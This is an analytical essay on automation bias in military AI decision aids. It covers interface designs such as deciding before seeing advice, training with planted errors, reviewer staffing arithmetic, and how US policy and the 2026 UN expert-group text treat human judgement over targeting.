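Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain that when a decision aid shows people only facts, they must still compare the options themselves, so the aid's mistakes influence them less. People who see a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives, especially if the aid is rarely wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues call this a paradox of decision aids, because greater reliability makes over-reliance more likely.

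Part of the paradox would appear even if an operator always used the best threshold for accepting advice, assuming that all mistakes are equally serious and her ability to tell right advice from wrong stays fixed at a d′ of 1.5.

| Aid's reliability | Share of wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted, per 100 recommendations | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 13 | 78 |
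| 80% | 57% | 11 | 85 |
| 95% | 89% | 4 | 95 |

As the aid improves, the operator accepts a larger share of its errors but fewer errors in total. An experimenter who looked only at the cases with wrong advice would conclude that the better aid had made her worse. Total harm rises only if the share of errors she accepts grows faster than the number of errors shrinks. Going from 60 to 80 per cent reliability halves the errors, so she would have to accept more than twice the share. That could happen if she stopped checking altogether, because in 100 cases she would then accept all 20 errors, compared with 13 of the 40 errors made by the less reliable aid.

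The Australian vehicle task seems to contradict these studies. Gegoff and colleagues found that students chose the better vehicle more often with recommendations than without them, and made correct decisions in 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4. But these figures are averages over all missions, and the recommendations were right in 82.5 per cent of them. If p is the aid's reliability, g the accuracy that a right recommendation adds and l the accuracy that a wrong one removes, recommendations improve average accuracy when

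p × g > (1 − p) × l

If right recommendations added 10 percentage points to accuracy and wrong ones removed 24, average accuracy would rise by about 4 points, roughly the students' gain. Recommendations can therefore raise average accuracy and still make the aid's errors more damaging. The average is probably what matters when choosing a search vehicle, but the damage from wrong recommendations may matter more when deciding whether to fire at an aircraft.

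Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise designers to automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily, but to automate decisions only moderately unless the software is perfectly reliable. This is reasonable for lethal decisions, though the crew of the USS Vincennes misread accurate information under stress. Working from analysis alone also takes effort, and students who had the aid's analysis but no recommendation rated their workload higher than students who had neither.

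### Deciding first

Designers can also hide the recommendation until the operator has recorded her own judgement. She then has to examine the evidence without knowing the aid's answer, and she will notice if it differs from her own.

The best evidence on the drawbacks of this design comes from a general laboratory task. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. In the second experiment, with 316 people recruited online, some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others saw it only after answering and could then change their answer. Some people in each group worked against an on-screen countdown.

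| | Advice first | Deciding first |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown: seconds per puzzle | 76 | 79 |
| No countdown: flawed advice followed | 41% | 36% |
| No countdown: accuracy score | 77% | 79% |
| Countdown: seconds per puzzle | 41 | 55 |
| Countdown: flawed advice followed | 59% | 44% |
| Countdown: accuracy score | 74% | 76% |

Without a countdown, it made no significant difference whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. With a countdown, people who saw the advice first followed flawed advice much more often, as critics of hurried approval would expect. People who decided first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because they also rejected some good advice.

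The extra seconds matter when cases keep arriving. In 20 minutes at these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles, compared with about 22 for someone who decided first. Accuracy was similar either way, so the faster person would get more puzzles right but also more wrong.

Some people may need the safeguard more than others. Participants who often followed flawed advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, deciding first raised their accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent, while for everyone else it mostly added time.

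Committing to an answer might also make people reluctant to give it up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), another laboratory study, examined 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42 per cent lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. Someone with an even chance of switching at one level of confidence would have a 37 per cent chance at the next level and a 25 per cent chance at the one after. Switching less when more confident is sensible if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. The analysis covered only trials in which people had answered first, so it cannot show that answering first made them less willing to switch.

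Answering before seeing the AI's advice does little to prevent over-reliance when people cannot check their answer. Unlike the West Point cadets, who could still see the aircraft, participants in the robot experiments usually changed their initial answer when the robot disagreed.

Some ways to encourage independent judgement are less demanding. In the hostile-ship task, Patton and colleagues kept the aid off until a participant's sixth move, partly so that people would gather their own evidence. They did not compare this with an aid that was on from the start, so the benefit of the delay is unknown.

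Another option is to show advice only when it differs from the operator's decision. Lafond, Labonté and colleagues (2020) describe Cognitive Shadow, software that learns how an operator usually decides and predicts what she would do in a new case. It can recommend a decision in advance or react to one she has already made. The second mode could give her the benefit of deciding first without making her read advice she already agrees with.

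### One alert under two interfaces

In an invented example, an air-defence operator responding to an alert spends her time checking five cues about an aircraft: its origin, altitude, transponder reply, any military electronic emissions, and any sign of weapons. She then applies a rule from the simulated radar task in *Supporting dynamic change detection*. Four or five threatening cues make the aircraft hostile, and two or three make it uncertain.

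The aid counts four threatening cues and labels the aircraft "hostile". However, one of the four, a radar emission, came from a different aircraft, so the correct label is "uncertain". The operator can discover this by checking the raw data. The times below are assumptions.

| Step | Recommendation first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and select the aircraft | 2 s | 2 s |
| Read the aid's label | 1 s | Hidden |
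| Check five cues | 10 s | 10 s |
| Record her own judgement | Not required | 2 s |
| Read the aid's label | Already seen | 1 s |
| Recheck two cues because she and the aid disagree | 4 s | 4 s |
| Confirm the final decision | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 19 s | 21 s |

An operator who checks every cue takes only two seconds longer if she has to record her own judgement before seeing the recommendation. But when the recommendation comes first, she can read "hostile" and confirm it in 5 seconds without checking any cues. When she must judge first, she has to look at the evidence unless she guesses, so the extra time goes mainly to checking she could otherwise skip. That may be why the two orders took almost the same time in the alien task until participants had to hurry.

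If she and the aid disagree on a quarter of alerts and she skips the four-second recheck on the rest, she takes an average of 16 seconds per alert when she checks fully after seeing a recommendation and 18 seconds when she makes her own judgement first. She can therefore handle at most 3.75 alerts a minute with the first interface and 3.3 with the second, and only if the alerts arrive at convenient moments.

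Real alerts arrive unevenly, so a queue forms well below those limits. If alerts arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and S is the time each one takes, the average wait before she can start on a new alert is

wait = λ × (average of S²) / [2 × (1 − λ × average of S)]

| Alerts per minute | Wait if she accepts without checking | Wait with recommendation first, full checking | Wait with judgement first |
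|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| 2 | Under 1 s | 9 s | 14 s |
| 3 | About 1 s | 32 s | 82 s |
| 4 | About 1 s | Queue keeps growing | Queue keeps growing |

If an operator must finish with each aircraft within an average of one minute of its alert, she can make her own judgement before seeing the recommendation only up to about 2.7 alerts a minute. If she sees the recommendation first and then checks it fully, the limit is about 3.2. Even at slower rates, many individual alerts would take more than a minute, so a cautious designer would set the limit lower.

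Above about four alerts a minute, neither interface gives the operator time to check every alert fully. If she has to record her own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, a queue builds up on the screen and a supervisor can see that something is wrong. If the recommendation appears first, she can keep pace with up to 12 alerts a minute by approving labels without checking them, and her output will look normal. It is then up to commanders to slow the flow of alerts or add operators.

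One compromise is to have the operator judge only some alerts before seeing the software's advice. If she judged one alert in five first and accepted the rest unchecked, she would need an average of 7.6 seconds per alert and could handle almost eight a minute. The software would have to choose those alerts at random, or by something that does not reveal its answer, such as the aircraft's distance from the base. If it hid its advice only when it was about to label an aircraft hostile, she would soon learn that a hidden label meant "hostile".

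### Letting operators choose how much explanation they see

If displayed reasons take time to read, operators might do best to open them only when necessary. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with the vehicle task, using 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. In some missions the students could choose between a simple display and a fuller one. The fuller display appeared immediately, so the only extra effort was reading it.

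The students chose the fuller display in 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. About a fifth of them never chose it. In the first experiment, students chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

Letting students choose between the two displays did not make their decisions more accurate than assigning everyone either one. Students with a choice accepted more correct advice than with the simple display, but they did not reject more wrong advice. They rated their workload higher when they had a choice in the first experiment, but not in the second.

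These results suggest a basic weakness in letting operators choose when to see an explanation. An operator asks for one when she already has doubts, but over-reliance is most dangerous when she has none. If the aid makes a mistake on a mission that looks easy, she may never open the display that would expose it.

Showing everyone the fuller display may not solve this either. In six experiments with this task, pooled by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants with the fuller display accepted right advice more often but did not reject wrong advice significantly more often. They also decided faster on average, so there is little reason to make users press a button to see a well-designed display.

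### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation gives an operator more help when she is overloaded and less when she is not. The trigger can be an event such as a missile launch, a drop in her performance, a change in her physiological signals, or a model's prediction that she is about to struggle.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe two encouraging experiments. In one, military air traffic controllers used an aid that planned aircraft descents. Measurements of their pupils and heart rhythms showed less strain when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. In the other, participants identified targets from a drone, rerouted a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In the adaptive version, software took over target identification only if a participant had detected fewer than half of the changes. In a fixed version, it took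 over at a preset point in the mission, however well the participant was doing. After that point, participants noticed the most changes with the adaptive version and the fewest without the software.

Triggers that switch software on when an operator's performance declines are slow, because the system may need from tens of seconds to many minutes to recognise the decline. The crew of the Vincennes had only about seven minutes in all. Triggers based on body signals could work faster, but as of 2007 nobody had shown that these signals were reliable in rough field conditions. Operators may also lose track of what the software is doing if it switches itself on and off. They could control the switching themselves, but that adds another decision when they are busiest.

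Switching a task between manual and automatic control can also keep workload higher for a while afterwards. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports this effect in three experiments with a total of 120 people doing several tasks at once. A system that switches too often could therefore add to the workload it is supposed to reduce.

Even a perfect measure of workload would not determine what kind of help to give. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* describes a hypothetical aircraft that detects an overloaded pilot and must then select a response, such as hiding less important alerts or changing the navigation display. Hiding alerts would give the pilot less to read, but it could cause an omission error if one of them mattered.

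The choice of which task the system helps with is crucial for over-reliance. If the system starts recommending targets when an operator is overloaded, it gives her advice just when she is least able to check it. Taking over the radio or the steering of a drone would be safer, because she would have more time to judge the target. For the drone experiment, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report results on workload and situation awareness, but not on how often people noticed mistakes by the target-identification software. Their results therefore do not show whether adaptive help reduces or increases over-reliance.

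### Aids that estimate their own reliability

An aid could also warn the operator about situations in which it tends to fail. Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026) reports that researchers are helping the defence company Thales add this ability to Cognitive Shadow. A second model searches for patterns in the first model's past errors and predicts how reliable that model will be in a new situation.

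Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the operator has time to check 20. If checking a wrong recommendation reveals the error nine times in ten, 20 random checks will catch about two errors. If the aid flags 20 doubtful cases that include seven of the errors, checking those will catch about six. The students in the vehicle task did no better with confidence labels, but they had enough time to check every recommendation. Flags could help more when operators are too busy to do that.

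The warnings depend on the errors the second model learned from. If an enemy uses a new kind of decoy, the flags may be no better than chance, and the operator would again catch about two errors. She could even do worse than with no warnings. Without them, she might have made time to check 50 recommendations and caught four or five errors, but now she over-relies on the warning system and assumes that the 80 unflagged recommendations are safe.

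The only results so far are from people working without the aid. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, had 35 people, mostly students, classify simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. They were right about 81 per cent of the time, and when they were wrong they tended to choose a less threatening category. In the three main scenarios, they correctly labelled 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect vessels.

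That pattern could carry over to software that learns from human decisions. If Cognitive Shadow learned from these participants, it might also be slow to call a vessel suspect, and then it would not flag an operator's identical mistake. It could still catch occasional slips, such as a miscounted cue. Schulze and colleagues plan to test the aid and its warnings in later stages, and should compare the errors people catch in flagged and unflagged cases.

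### Training with planted errors

Instructors can plant errors in an aid's advice during training and tell operators afterwards which ones they missed. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tried this with 40 French military aircrew. While flying low over terrain in a virtual-reality cockpit, the participants judged ten target proposals from accompanying drones. Each proposal described where a target lay relative to a landmark, and half were wrong. Participants had up to 10 seconds to answer.

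After the first flight, 18 of the 40 participants practised on 160 more proposals at a desk computer for about 45 minutes, with feedback after each answer. The other 22 did not practise. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | Trained: before | Trained: after | Untrained: first flight | Untrained: second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Average response time | 7.5 s | 6.0 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

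Training nearly halved the trained group's errors and made the group faster, whereas measures that improve accuracy rarely avoid slowing people down. Workload ratings fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the training did not make the flight feel noticeably easier.

Before training, the crews did no better than guessing. Assuming the trained crews had no bias towards accepting or rejecting proposals, their sensitivity rose from about 0.1 to 1.35. They probably learned how to compare the description with the picture rather than becoming more suspicious of the drones. That is useful because an operator who can check faster can check more.

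But people who use an aid that is wrong half the time learn to expect errors constantly. If these crews kept the same habits with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time, then out of 100 proposals they would reject about four of the five wrong ones, but also about 24 of the 95 right ones. Hurault and colleagues report only the overall error rate, so their results do not show whether training changed how readily crews accepted proposals.

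A two-stage course might avoid this problem. Crews could first practise with an aid that makes many errors, to learn how to check its advice, and then with one as reliable as the real aid, to learn how often to expect errors. Instructors could keep planting occasional errors in later exercises. With the aid in the earlier example, an operator would meet a real error only about once in 20 shifts. One planted error per shift would give her 20 more chances over that period to practise catching errors. Instructors would need to be able to stop any she missed before someone acted on them. They should also count how much good advice she rejects, in case the exercises teach her to distrust all the aid's advice.

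## Orders, staffing and law for human oversight

Training and interface design do little to help an operator who has no time to check a recommendation, or who expects to get in trouble for rejecting one. Her commander and government control both conditions. Most of their rules call for human involvement in some form, but few specify how much time or information the human needs.

### Three standards of human involvement

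"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before it happens. The standard requires only approval, so an officer who glances at a target for three seconds and clicks "approve" meets it as fully as one who studies the imagery for half an hour. Kahn argues that the phrase creates a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

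American policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander may exercise this judgement well before anyone fires. One who decides where to place an air-defence battery, what it may shoot at and when to switch on its automatic mode has exercised judgement, even if nobody approves each shot. American officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, since a ship under missile attack and a planned raid on a city call for different arrangements. But this flexibility also lets an armed force describe almost any arrangement as appropriate.

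The Red Cross and many campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", which no treaty defines. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of talks on autonomous weapons, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots says two of its core components are that users must understand well enough how a system functions and must sufficiently limit its operation and effects. Pakistan's delegate added that people can judge whether a system's effects will be lawful only if its behaviour is predictable and consistent. Approving every shot is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this standard.

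An approval reflects a judgement only if the person giving it has some evidence besides the aid's output, enough time and skill to assess that evidence, and real freedom to refuse. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that deferring to an aid interferes with an operator's duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. If they are right, approving a strike without exercising that judgement is troubling even when the target turns out to be valid.

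### American policy and the Political Declaration

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing, training, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and rank possible targets for the operator, so the directive covers decision aids that are part of a weapon system, but not stand-alone software such as Maven, which gives its output to people who then choose a weapon.

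Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update, and that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that in June the president told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

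The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a wider scope but no legal force. Its training clause, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, refers to "military AI capabilities", which include decision aids as well as weapons.

Evidence for this remedy is mixed. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Practice made the French aircrews described earlier more accurate, but only at one kind of check. States that want to honour the clause should probably train operators to check particular kinds of advice, instead of just warning them about bias.

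Civilian law has a similar weakness. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires providers of high-risk AI to help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

### The United Nations text

A UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) negotiated elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text.

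The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommended that states "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". According to Kahn and colleagues, a draft from May 2025 had asked them to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. The removal of "detect" matters because a government that never measures automation bias cannot know whether its countermeasures work.

The December draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly through limits on target types, area, duration and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. It recommended training and understandable interfaces, but had no clause on how much time a person should have to review a target, or on what happens to someone who refuses to approve one.

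The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A United Nations transcript shows that the provision on automation bias was still in the draft the day before, when Peru's delegate praised it. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and major changes at the last minute, so the adopted wording may differ from the December draft.

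One late change replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original but accepted the new version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both terms. Turkey said it does not read either term as creating a new legal standard or requiring constant, direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day.

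For decision aids, the definition of an autonomous weapon matters more than any of this wording. The December draft covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. On the final day, the chair explained that the agreed definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A weapon that can choose targets within a category, such as any tank in an area, would count as autonomous, but one that attacks a particular formation chosen by the attack's planners would not.

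If an aid recommends a building, an officer approves it in three seconds, and a missile flies to those coordinates, the missile is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, because a person selected the target. The text, including its clause on automation bias, therefore does not cover the attack, even if the officer exercised no judgement. This is a serious gap, because rubber-stamping is mainly a problem with systems that require human approval.

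JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented member states from authorising negotiations on a binding autonomous weapons treaty on 21 November, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty.

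Two other statements that month commit nobody to anything specific. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. So far this is a proposal for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

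| Rule | Force | Does it cover decision aids? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binds the US armed forces | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Political commitment | Yes |
| UN expert group's text (2026) | Not binding | No, only weapons able to engage without an operator's intervention |
| International humanitarian law | Binding | Yes, because the duty to verify targets applies whatever tools a force uses |

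A commander who uses a stand-alone aid therefore has a general legal duty to verify targets and a political promise about training, but almost no specific instructions on how to organise the review.

### The time available for each target

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, also puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran at 1,000. At that rate, ten teams each examining one target at a time would have had 14.4 minutes per target, and a single team would have had 86 seconds.

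Nobody can tell from this figure how many reviewers there really were, or when they did their work. If planners had vetted 800 of the targets before the war, for example, ten cells would have had 72 minutes for each of the other 200. The calculation is therefore no evidence that anyone approved a target carelessly. It is more useful to a commander who wants to know how many reviewers a given tempo requires:

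cells needed = targets per day × minutes per review × reviews per target / minutes each cell works per day

For 1,000 targets a day and cells that work around the clock, the results are as follows.

| Time for each review | Cells needed, one review per target | Cells needed, two separate reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 7 |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 42 |
| 60 minutes | 42 | 84 |

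Reviewers also need rest. If each cell reviews targets for 45 minutes in every hour, two separate half-hour reviews of each target would take 56 cells. Staffing those cells in three eight-hour shifts would take 168 teams a day.

This is a lot of people, but perhaps not too many for a force that can attack 1,000 targets in a day. If an aid saves as much labour as Maven apparently did for the 18th Airborne Corps, a commander could assign some of the freed staff as reviewers.

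### A cap on decisions per reviewer

A commander could limit how many targets each reviewer decides on per shift. A reviewer who spends six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing, at half an hour per target, can handle 12.

None of the experiments in earlier sections tested such a cap. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from studies of deadlines. In the alien-medicine task, for example, people who saw the AI's advice before answering followed more of its flawed recommendations when they faced a countdown. That is a good reason to give reviewers more time, but it doesn't show how much they need, or whether they would use the extra time to check targets rather than approve all 12 in the first hour.

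A cap on the number of targets each operator reviews also needs a rule for targets above the limit. Letting them go ahead unreviewed would make matters worse, so they must wait or go to another reviewer. If a backlog builds up, the commander can see that there are too few reviewers for the tempo he has ordered.

### A second reviewer who does not see the advice

Another option is to have two people review each target and hide the aid's recommendation from one of them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a colleague is not enough. The evidence for hiding the advice comes mainly from experiments in which people decided before seeing it. In the alien task, deciding first made hurried people less likely to follow flawed advice, but the same person gave both answers, so the experiment did not test a second reviewer.

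Two reviewers may also miss the same errors for the same reason. In a hypothetical example, an aid recommends 100 wrong targets, 40 of them because a database is out of date. A reviewer who relies on that database misses all 40, along with 30 per cent of the other 60.

| Who reviews the targets | Wrong targets that get through, of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer using the database | 58 |
| Two reviewers using the same database | 45 |
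| One using the database, one using recent images | 17 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer with recent images misses 30 per cent of errors of either kind, independently of her colleague. In this example, a separate source of information helps much more than simply adding a second reviewer.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how agreement between sources can mislead a commander. In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, more than 20 hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, but Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

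Adding a second reviewer takes staff time and can also lead to more valid targets being rejected. If each reviewer independently and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of valid targets and either can veto a strike, together they reject 19 per cent. A commander could instead send disagreements to a third person, which would reduce the number of valid targets rejected but take longer.

### Authority to refuse

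Reviewers may approve targets they doubt if refusing would damage their careers. Let q be the chance, in a reviewer's opinion, that a target is wrong. B is the blame she expects for approving a wrong target, and P is the penalty for refusing a valid one. If she thinks only of her own interests, she refuses when

q × B > (1 − q) × P, or equivalently q > P / (P + B)

If the blame for a wrongful strike (B) equals the penalty for refusing (P), she refuses only targets that she thinks are more likely wrong than right. If the penalty is a quarter of the blame, she refuses whenever she sees more than a 20 per cent chance of error. With no penalty, any doubt is enough for her to refuse, and she might refuse nearly every target.

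A sensible rule would protect anyone who refuses honestly and gives a reason, while the commander still counts mistaken refusals. The reviewer also needs the power to stop the strike, at least until someone else has reviewed it, because recording her objection while the attack goes ahead would not be enough.

There is little evidence for this arrangement. None of the experiments described earlier varied the penalty for refusing. Israeli staff reportedly felt pressure to produce targets, which makes it plausible that penalties discourage refusals but does not show by how much. Protection would also not help a reviewer who, like Ramos, had no reason to doubt what she was seeing.

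### Records of approvals and overrides

A log could record each recommendation, the reviewer's decision, how long she took and which evidence she opened. If she approved 200 targets in an hour without opening an image, her commander would see it. Pakistan's delegate argued at the UN talks that nobody can establish individual accountability after an attack unless the system's behaviour is traceable and explainable.

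An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. A reviewer who rejects 2 per cent of recommendations may be rubber-stamping a poor aid or using a very good one sensibly. Outcomes only partly settle which, because when a reviewer rejects a strike, there is often no reason to find out what was in the building.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Investigating known failures misses the mistakes that nobody noticed, so a board should also re-examine a random sample of approvals and refusals. The sample would need to be large, because if the board checked 100 approvals and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or 30 wrong targets in every 1,000 approved.

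These are proposals, and there is no experimental evidence that logging makes reviewers more careful. Records are still worth keeping, because without them an armed force cannot tell whether its other arrangements work.

### Testing the operator and the aid together

Joint testing has the best evidence behind it, because experiments have repeatedly shown that an aid's accuracy poorly predicts its users' accuracy. In the hostile-ship task, a government that tested only the software would have overestimated users' accuracy by 12 percentage points.

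The UN group's December draft recommended testing with "realistic simulations". In the final week of talks, the chair said delegations were unsure what "realistic" meant, and a UN transcript shows Australia asking the group to put the word back into the clause. The word is worth including because a test with rested operators, one target at a time and no radio traffic would reveal little about how operators perform in war.

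Testing reviewers at several speeds could also help a commander decide how many targets they should review per hour. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted errors at two targets an hour, 75 per cent at four and 45 per cent at eight. Four would then be a reasonable limit, because the catch rate falls by only 5 percentage points between two and four but by 30 between four and eight. The testers would also have to count the valid targets that reviewers reject, since reviewers who rejected everything would catch every error.

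### Losing speed to an opponent

The main objection to all these limits is that an enemy may not adopt them. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting in their command structures with decision aids that shorten the time between detecting and attacking a target. A force that waits for a second reviewer may lose track of an enemy's mobile missile launcher or be hit by its missiles.

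The usual reply is that attacking the wrong targets faster is no advantage. A hypothetical example shows how far this is true. A decision aid proposes 1,000 targets in a day, 800 of them valid. One force attacks them all. Another has time to review only 600, and its reviewers reject 85 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the valid ones.

| | Attacks everything | Attacks only what passes review |
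|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 1,000 | 474 |
| Valid targets attacked | 800 | 456 |
| Wrong targets attacked | 200 | 18 |

The careful force avoids 182 wrongful attacks but gives up 344 valid ones. If both forces have unlimited weapons, careful review is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack does at least about 1.9 times as much harm as a valid one does good. Many people would accept that ratio when the wrong target may be a school, but the lost speed is a real disadvantage.

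When weapons are scarce, however, reviewing targets improves military results as well as protecting civilians, because every missile fired at a wrong target leaves one fewer for a valid target. If each force has only 474 missiles and uses one per target, the force that reviews its targets hits 456 valid ones, while the force that doesn't hits about 379.

Limits should also depend on the task. A battery with a minute to stop an incoming missile cannot wait for a second opinion, so its commander has to decide beforehand where and against what it may fire automatically. A planned strike on a building usually allows more time, because the target does not move.
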